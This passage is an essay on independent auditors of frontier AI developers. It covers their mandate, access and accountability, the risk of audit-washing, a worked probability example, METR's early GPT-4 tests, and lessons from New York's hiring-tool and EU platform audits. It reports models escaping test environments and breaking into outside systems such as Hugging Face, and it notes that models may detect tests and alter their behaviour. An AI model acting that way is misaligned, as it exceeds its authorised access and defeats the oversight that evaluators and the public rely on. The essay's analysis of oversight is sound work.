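# Independent auditors of frontier AI: their mandate, their accountability, and the risk that they add opacity

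## What an independent AI auditor is and how the role arose

An independent auditor of frontier AI is an outside organisation that examines a frontier developer's models, practices or claims and reports a judgment on them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For years, outside checks on their work interested mainly specialists. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of six large technology companies, the US president and nearly thirty governments had endorsed the idea, but most of the details were still undecided, including what the auditors should judge, how much they should see, and who should check the auditors.

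Any audit involves three parties: the company that holds the evidence, the auditor who inspects it, and the people who rely on the auditor's report because they cannot inspect the evidence themselves. In finance, these people are shareholders and lenders; in AI, they are customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public whom a failure might hurt. The audit is for their benefit, but they usually do not choose the auditor.

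*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems cannot simply publish everything and let outsiders judge. Some details ought to stay confidential, because a full account of how a model might help with a biological weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would also be useful to attackers. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An auditor bound to secrecy can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so it is partly advocacy. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes the underlying problem. He wrote of his company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand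 His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this line as the most telling in Amodei's essay.

### Internal review, contract testing and audit

Developers test their own models during training and before release, and some have a separate internal team to question the results. Insiders know the systems best, but they work for the firm that wants to ship the product. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, says insiders may go easy on a model because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing things down.

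In contractor testing, a developer gives an outside specialist group access to a model for a limited job, often shortly before release. The group measures the model's ability in areas such as hacking or biology, or looks for behaviour such as lying. The results may appear in the system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model, though there can be little detail about how the testers reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage and colleagues add that this work is done under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

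An independent audit in their sense is more demanding, because the auditor uses deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The auditor should be able to set its own criteria and metrics, whereas a contractor may just be confirming the company's choice of them.

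Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe these differences. At the lowest level, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

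People use these terms more loosely in public debate. "Evaluator" properly means an auditor whose main work is testing models, but companies and journalists use it for any auditor. The same organisation may also test a model under contract and investigate its developer a month later.

### What an auditor can examine

The most familiar object of an audit is the model itself, including what it can do and what it tends to do without being asked. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers then fixed. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

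An auditor can instead examine the safeguards around the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft. Auditors often test these safeguards by attacking them. They can examine the company's governance too, meaning who can delay a release, whether warnings reach decision-makers, and what happens to employees who raise them. Apollo Research also lists audits of training plans and deployment decisions, arguing that it is better to catch a dangerous system before it exists or before anyone connects it to the internet. Finally, an auditor can investigate incidents, as accident investigators do after a plane crash.

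Auditing one of these objects does not replace auditing the others. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation. For example, a model can pass every test and still do harm because a company runs it carelessly, even if the company never releases it.

Much of an auditor's work starts from the developer's safety framework, a published document in which the developer states which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it will act, and how it will act. An auditor's mandate consists of the question it must answer, the standard it applies, and the people who are meant to receive the answer. Checking whether a company followed its own framework is a different mandate from judging whether its safeguards are good enough, and a company with an undemanding framework could do well on the first and badly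 on the second.

An auditor's authority covers what it can demand and what its findings oblige others to do. Its accountability is its duty to explain its work to somebody who can check it and impose consequences if it was bad. An auditor may have plenty of access but little authority or accountability. It might work in the developer's offices and read internal documents all day, yet have no power to delay a release, and nobody outside could tell whether it had examined the evidence carefully. Apollo Research itself holds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to ensure that they improve safety.

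### How the role moved to the centre in 2026

In 2023, before the current debate, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported that the pledges did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

A series of incidents in the summer of 2026, in which models under test got into real outside systems, changed the politics. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that in July several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased ones, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which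 its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third parties' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. The failures lay partly in the companies' own test arrangements. Outsiders could have learned from a hacking score how capable these models were, but not whether the test environment was secure.

OpenAI turned to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, for the post-mortem. Two METR employees and a contractor wrote a report on how the models had escaped and breached Hugging Face, and METR said it took no payment for the work, according to CNBC (2026). Meanwhile, the government was preparing its own procedure for vetting frontier models before release, but had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, in *‘Baffling’: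 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. The first step of his plan was the embedded evaluator, an outside team with continuing access to the company much like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how they turn out. He compared it to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is a little generous to the proposal, because bank supervisors act for a regulator and these evaluators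 would not.

Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depended on others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed to letting others check what it does, which is a serious measure, but not to slowing down by itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day that employee-like access for evaluators was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Within weeks OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators.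 OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

In September, while the role of independent auditor was still taking shape, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. They included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the letter urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control of their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggested that each developer admit several evaluation groups, all with the same access as its own safety staff. This would matter a good deal if companies did it, because a second group with equal access is one of the few parties that could tell if the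 first had missed something.

Nearly 30 countries backed an international joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry, and California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could use their combined economic weight to get the largest companies to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubted that an international framework could make much progress before the United States had a domestic one.

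What the United States had by the end of the month was voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI arm signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Under it each company should do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as people intend) during training and deployment;
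- empower an internal team to make sure those controls work;
- partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

The wording reported by Tom's Hardware is narrower than it first appears. An auditor who follows it checks whether controls work as the company intended and reports to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four points provides for a public report.

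The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", though its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judges that it added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. The accord was a bigger move for the administration. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that officials had distrusted the likely auditors because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

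By November embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed both auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation. On 3 December the six signatories agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a government statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord had given auditors a different job, which was to check that controls operate as intended. The companies also said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

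### Who the auditors are

Those auditors have to come from a very small field. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, which promotes government licensing of AI auditors, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR is the most prominent. Apollo Research audits AI systems for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, with an initial focus on models that deceive their developers. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Accenture, by contrast, is a giant consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is supplying embedded evaluators to Anthropic.

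Apart from Accenture, the auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC. METR's funding is growing, however. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Skilled people are harder to find quickly than money, and those who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked with the developers or alongside their staff.

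There is therefore more demand for auditors than there are people to do the work or rules to govern it. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. An auditor hired on such terms could give outsiders information about a frontier developer that they had no other way to get, but could also leave them trusting a second organisation whose work they cannot inspect, as well as the developer. The question is which terms of the auditor's appointment determine the outcome.

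## How an auditor can leave the public knowing less

Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can check what the developer reports about its own models. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing in the summer of 2026 that their models had got out of test environments. But he pointed out that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing on the same problem. An auditor is supposed to solve it by giving the public a judgment in place of the evidence.

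An auditor's report of no serious problem is evidence of safety only to the extent that the auditor would have reported a problem if one existed. To judge that, readers of an AI audit need to know what question the auditor was answering, what it saw, and what it was free to publish.

The terms of an audit are often as private as the evidence itself. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what goes into their reports, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called transparency "quite poor overall right now". Readers therefore have to guess the terms, and they will probably guess generously, because they know the word "audit" from company accounts, where law and professional standards set most of the terms. They can end up more confident than the audit warrants.

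A standard result in decision theory is that free information cannot, on average, harm a person who knows how it came about and reasons correctly from it. An audit might still leave the public worse informed in two ways. Readers may misjudge how the report came about, even when the auditor is scrupulously honest. The audit may also change what other people do. A regulator might drop an inspection it had planned, or a developer might publish less of its own evidence now that an auditor has seen it, and such losses could leave even careful readers knowing less.

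### Where readers go wrong

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to assume that the auditor examined more than it did. Accountants have argued for decades about a similar problem, which they call the "expectations gap". Much of the public thought financial auditors were there to catch fraud, while the auditors thought their job was to give an opinion on the accounts. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power treats the gap as a lasting feature of auditing that better public education would not remove.

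The word "embedded" can mislead in a similar way. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Anyone who remembered that promise and then saw the word "embedded" would naturally think OpenAI had kept its promise.

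Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is in the highest, with six people who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has described these tiers openly, but a customer who hears only that independent evaluators have examined Claude will not know which tier they were in.

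System cards can also confuse readers, because they mix outside tests with the developer's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. A reader who does not look up each evaluation may mistake a long list of results for a long list of outside checks.

A reader who knows what an auditor set out to examine may still not know how little time it had. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, and that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Readers of the disclosure can give the result less weight. Without it, they would have seen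 a respected specialist's name beside the test and no sign that it was rushed.

Readers can allow for a short report more easily than for one that was never published. When an auditor needs the company's permission to publish, outsiders who see no report cannot tell whether the auditor found nothing, is still working, or found something the company wants to keep quiet. The published reports will tend to be the favourable ones, even if nobody lies. Companies may block very few reports, but the public cannot know how many.

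### When nobody answers for the result

Suppose a model causes serious harm after an audit. The developer can say outside experts reviewed it. The auditor can say it answered the question in its contract and the decision to release was the developer's. The regulator can say it relied on the system of independent audits. All of this may be true, and an injured person would still not know whom to blame. A vague mandate makes this more likely, because nobody can show that the auditor failed if its task was never clearly defined.

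Torchbearer Community, an advocacy newsletter critical of the whole evaluation regime, argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if somebody has to act on them. Some evidence so far supports this. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 significant adverse findings about frontier models and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them, or 86%. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the people who found them. That would be good for safety, but readers of the original finding still wouldn't know whether the problem remained.

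Torchbearer Community also warns that outside evaluations may shift the burden of proof. Before an audit, a developer has to persuade people that its model is safe. Afterwards, it can refer them to the auditor, and critics have to explain what the auditor missed without having seen any of the evidence. This is mostly a prediction so far, and there is little documentation of frontier developers deflecting questions this way. In one small instance, which concerns the auditor more than the developer, NPR asked Accenture about evaluating Anthropic while also having a business relationship with it. Accenture referred the reporter to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the potential conflict.

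An audit can also leave the public knowing more by giving critics an independent assessment to cite. METR's original review (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. Before that review, an outsider who suspected as much had only Anthropic's own report as evidence.

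### Audit-washing and the audit society

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu named the worst of these outcomes "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing by polluting companies. It means using an audit to suggest safety or compliance that the audit did not establish. Goodman and Trehu argue that a poor audit can be worse than useless, because it gives false assurance and may excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

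Goodman and Trehu put much of the blame for audit-washing on loose definitions. People use "audit" for a company's review of itself, a consultant's check of one product, and an investigation by an adversarial outsider. A law or pledge that simply calls for an audit leaves the company to choose among these. Goodman and Trehu therefore want anyone who calls for an audit to specify who will conduct it, what it will cover, what standards it will use, and what will follow from it. On this view, a company can audit-wash without deliberately deceiving anybody, by choosing the cheapest review that counts as an audit and letting the public assume it was the most demanding kind.

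Power offers a broader explanation of why societies put up with this. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, environmental management and many other fields. Power attributed the spread to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that audits did not have to work especially well to multiply. Politicians and managers had large ambitions for auditing, while auditors carried out modest and sometimes obscure tasks. Nobody had to reconcile the two because the word "audit" was vague.

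Organisations also adapted to the auditors by building internal control systems and keeping records that an outsider could check. Auditors increasingly examined those systems instead of the work itself. It is much easier to confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors than to judge how good its surgeons are, but an outsider who learns that the procedure is in order has learned little about the surgery. Power's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", refers to the comfort of knowing that somebody has checked.

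The White House accord fits the book's argument. An auditor who checks only that controls operate as intended, as the accord asks, could confirm that a monitoring system runs smoothly without considering whether it monitors for the right things.

Still, Power's thesis is an interpretation of how institutions behave and does not measure how often audits mislead people. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to criticisms of his earlier book, including one about the mechanism by which the effects he described persist and change. He answers it with a model of how the audit trail, the records that organisations keep so that somebody can check them, gradually shapes the organisation. The thesis is also harder to apply directly to frontier AI than to his cases, because evaluators can test the model itself and need not rely only on procedures and paperwork, though a contract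 or an accord may well restrict them to those.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 frontier models have a serious problem and that auditors never raise a false alarm.

A strong auditor finds 60% of the problems and always publishes what it finds. It reports 180 problems and issues 820 clean reports. Of the models with clean reports, 120 have a problem the auditor missed, so a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 30% to about 15%.

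If 300 of 1,000 models have a problem, a weak auditor that finds 20% of the problems finds 60. If it publishes half of those, the public learns of 30 problems and sees 970 clean reports, 30 of which omit a problem the auditor found. Of these 970 models, 270 have a problem. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a problem only from 30% to about 28%, so the reader learns very little from it.

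In general, let *p* be the chance of a problem before the audit, and let *d* be the chance that the auditor finds an existing problem and publishes it. The chance of a problem after a clean report is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The strong auditor's *d* is 0.6, and the weak auditor's is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Narrow scope lowers *d*, just as suppression does. If the strong auditor's contract covered only half of the possible problems, its *d* would fall to 0.3, and the chance of a problem after a clean report would be 23%.

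A reader might mistake the weak audit for the strong one, much as investors before 2008 assumed that top credit ratings were as reliable for mortgage securities as for corporate bonds. After a clean report, this reader believes the chance of a problem is 15%, when it is 28%. Among the 970 models with clean reports, the reader expects about 142 problems, but there are 270. Someone who had never heard of the audit would say 30% for every model and be right on average, so the reader of the audit is worse calibrated, meaning their estimates match the actual frequencies less well.

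Accuracy involves more than calibration, because the misled reader still learns of 30 real problems. Forecasters often use the Brier score to capture both calibration and what the reader has learned. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better.

| Reader's situation | Belief after a clean report | True chance after a clean report | Brier score |
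|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 30% (no report to read) | 30% (no report to read) | 0.210 |
| Strong audit, correctly understood | 15% | 15% | 0.102 |
| Weak audit, correctly understood | 28% | 28% | 0.195 |
| Weak audit, mistaken for the strong one | 15% | 28% | 0.212 |

So the misled reader does slightly worse than someone with no audit, even with credit for the 30 warnings. With these numbers, this happens only if the auditor publishes fewer than about 11% of the existing problems. A mediocre audit that people overrate can still improve their overall accuracy, so critics who say that any weak audit is worse than none are overstating their case.

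An audit can lead to a bad decision even when it improves overall accuracy. Imagine a hospital that will use a model only if the chance of a serious problem is below 20%, and would refuse it without an audit. If the hospital mistakes the weak auditor for the strong one, it will accept any model with a clean report, at a real risk of 28%. It would also wrongly accept a model with a clean report from the strong auditor whose contract covered only half the problems. The real risk would then be 23%, although the hospital's overall accuracy would be better than with no audit.

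This confusion also hurts good auditors. Suppose a reader thinks a clean report is equally likely to have come from the strong auditor or the weak one. The reader should then put the chance at about 21%. The strong auditor's work would justify 15%, but the auditor can't benefit from that unless readers can tell which auditor wrote the report.

Nobody knows these percentages for frontier AI. A developer that withheld findings might well withhold the most alarming ones, which would make a clean report less reassuring about the problems that matter most.

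### METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude

Even people who work on AI safety appear to have overestimated an auditor's access to models. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported in 2024 that many people in AI safety thought METR had ongoing relationships that gave it access to models before deployment, when it seemed to have had no special access since those early tests.

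METR then published a clarification saying that it had never intended to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and that "we should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy.

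METR had also lacked the necessary access. It was testing GPT-4 for power-seeking abilities, but OpenAI gave it several early versions and not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). The final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. An early version's failure in the tests was therefore weak evidence about the model the public received. A reliable judgment would require further experiments on the final version, with METR's own fine-tuning.

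These details about access all come from the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which METR quoted in its clarification. OpenAI had stated the limits and METR had not claimed to be an auditor, but people still got the wrong impression. More people heard that an outside group had tested the model than learned which version it had tested. Evidently, printing the limits somewhere in a long document is not enough, and an auditor that wants readers to notice them has to put them next to the conclusion.

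The clarification also weakens the argument that those early tests prove the companies were already submitting to outside oversight. If the testers had found something alarming, they could not have told the public, and no rule obliged the companies to delay. In the worked example's terms, *d* was close to zero unless the companies chose to publish.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

Publishing more is the natural remedy for opacity, but it reaches its limits fairly quickly in frontier AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety-relevant information from the public. Publishing it could help attackers, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

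Dangerous information and commercial secrets deserve different treatment. Publishing a weapons method would endanger readers, so they share the developer's interest in keeping it secret. Commercial secrecy mainly protects the developer, and readers have to trust the company's judgment of how sensitive the information is. The two categories can overlap, since a training technique that helps a competitor could also speed up the development of dangerous models.

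An auditor's judgment can still substitute for secret evidence if readers can reasonably estimate how likely the auditor was to find a problem and report it. METR's later work shows some of what this takes. METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. It found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Outsiders could therefore see where text had been removed, and they knew that someone who had read the full report did not think the redactions were hiding bad news. METR also criticised Anthropic's claim about whether Claude Opus 4 could hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because the claim did not specify which tasks it covered, and this criticism made METR's approval of the redactions easier to believe.

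An auditor has to be as open about what it did not check as about what it did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff use the models. The review also says that METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Without that disclosure, a reader who knew of METR's earlier opinion on redactions could easily have assumed that METR had judged these omissions too.

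Auditors also differ in their freedom to publish bad news. Under the terms Reuters describes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Because of these terms, a favourable report from METR is worth more than one from an equally honest and skilled evaluator who would have needed permission to publish an unfavourable one.

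These conditions let an outsider judge how far to rely on the auditor, but they cannot replace the missing evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions and warn readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. A careful reader can tell from that warning roughly how much of the case is hidden, but to learn whether METR interpreted the hidden part correctly, the reader would need to hear from a second person who had seen it and had no incentive to agree with METR.

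## What audits of algorithms required by law have shown

Two laws already require outside audits of companies' algorithms, and researchers now have enough reports from each to study. New York City began enforcing audits of automated hiring tools in July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first reports in late 2024. Both laws rely on private auditors, as the plans for frontier AI do, though neither was written for frontier AI.

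### New York's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In one example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool screens résumés, and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) go through. White applicants have the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

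(170 / 390) ÷ (412 / 797) ≈ 0.84.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor makes this comparison by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could post it, notify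 candidates and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

The employer decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The city does not approve auditors, but they must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor and must not have helped build the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

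### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute asked 155 students to look for the audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on job sites. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

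The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have chosen not to post an audit with bad results. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and no outsider could check. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they could count the employers that complied but not those that failed to comply when they should have.

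The audits that employers posted contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. *Null Compliance* presents selective publication as a likely but unproven explanation. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Auditors have some interest in describing the market as full of problems, but one employer took its audit down before the *Null Compliance* study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

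An employer has a good reason to hide a bad result. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more, and the posted ratio would help the plaintiff. New York State made such suits more likely in December 2025. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a new state law under which a hiring practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. The change gives employers more reason to test their tools, but also more reason not to post a poor result.

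The city did little to find out who was hiding information. That same month the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 posted audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. It also reports that the department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, even though it has said in testimony that it is not an expert in AI.

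The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, a new research division of 36 specialists, and a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. But the department's $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026 concerned delivery workers' pay, and it is too early to tell whether hiring audits will get the same attention. Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law. Its own law on hiring tools, due to take effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants and employees and does not require the bias audits that are central to New York's, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim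 at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. Some of these duties are quite precise, such as telling people promptly what the platform decided about a post they reported. Others are very broad, such as the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health.

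The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty. "Positive" means the auditor is reasonably sure the company complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not change the conclusion. "Negative" means the company did not comply.

Another regulation from the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, sets out how the audits must be done. The auditor must state the criteria it used, analyse the evidence itself, and run tests, including tests of algorithms, wherever it has reasonable doubts. On systemic risk, it must consider whether the company assessed the risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This is close to an adequacy assessment, which judges whether safeguards are good enough. New York requires much less of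 its auditors.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19, with Wikipedia the only exception. A company received a negative overall opinion if it failed to meet even one of its duties, so the opinion hardly helps a reader distinguish a platform that sent some notices late from one that ignored a serious danger.

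Most opinions on the duties concerning systemic risk were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones. By contrast, in the 2024/2025 reports, the duty to notify people promptly of decisions on content and tell them how to appeal drew more negative opinions than any other. KPMG found that 43% of the reports included a negative opinion on it. Auditors were evidently more willing to fail a company for missing a deadline than for failing to understand the harm its service might do. Companies may have been worse at meeting deadlines, but the way the auditors worked suggests another explanation.

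### Benchmarks written by the companies

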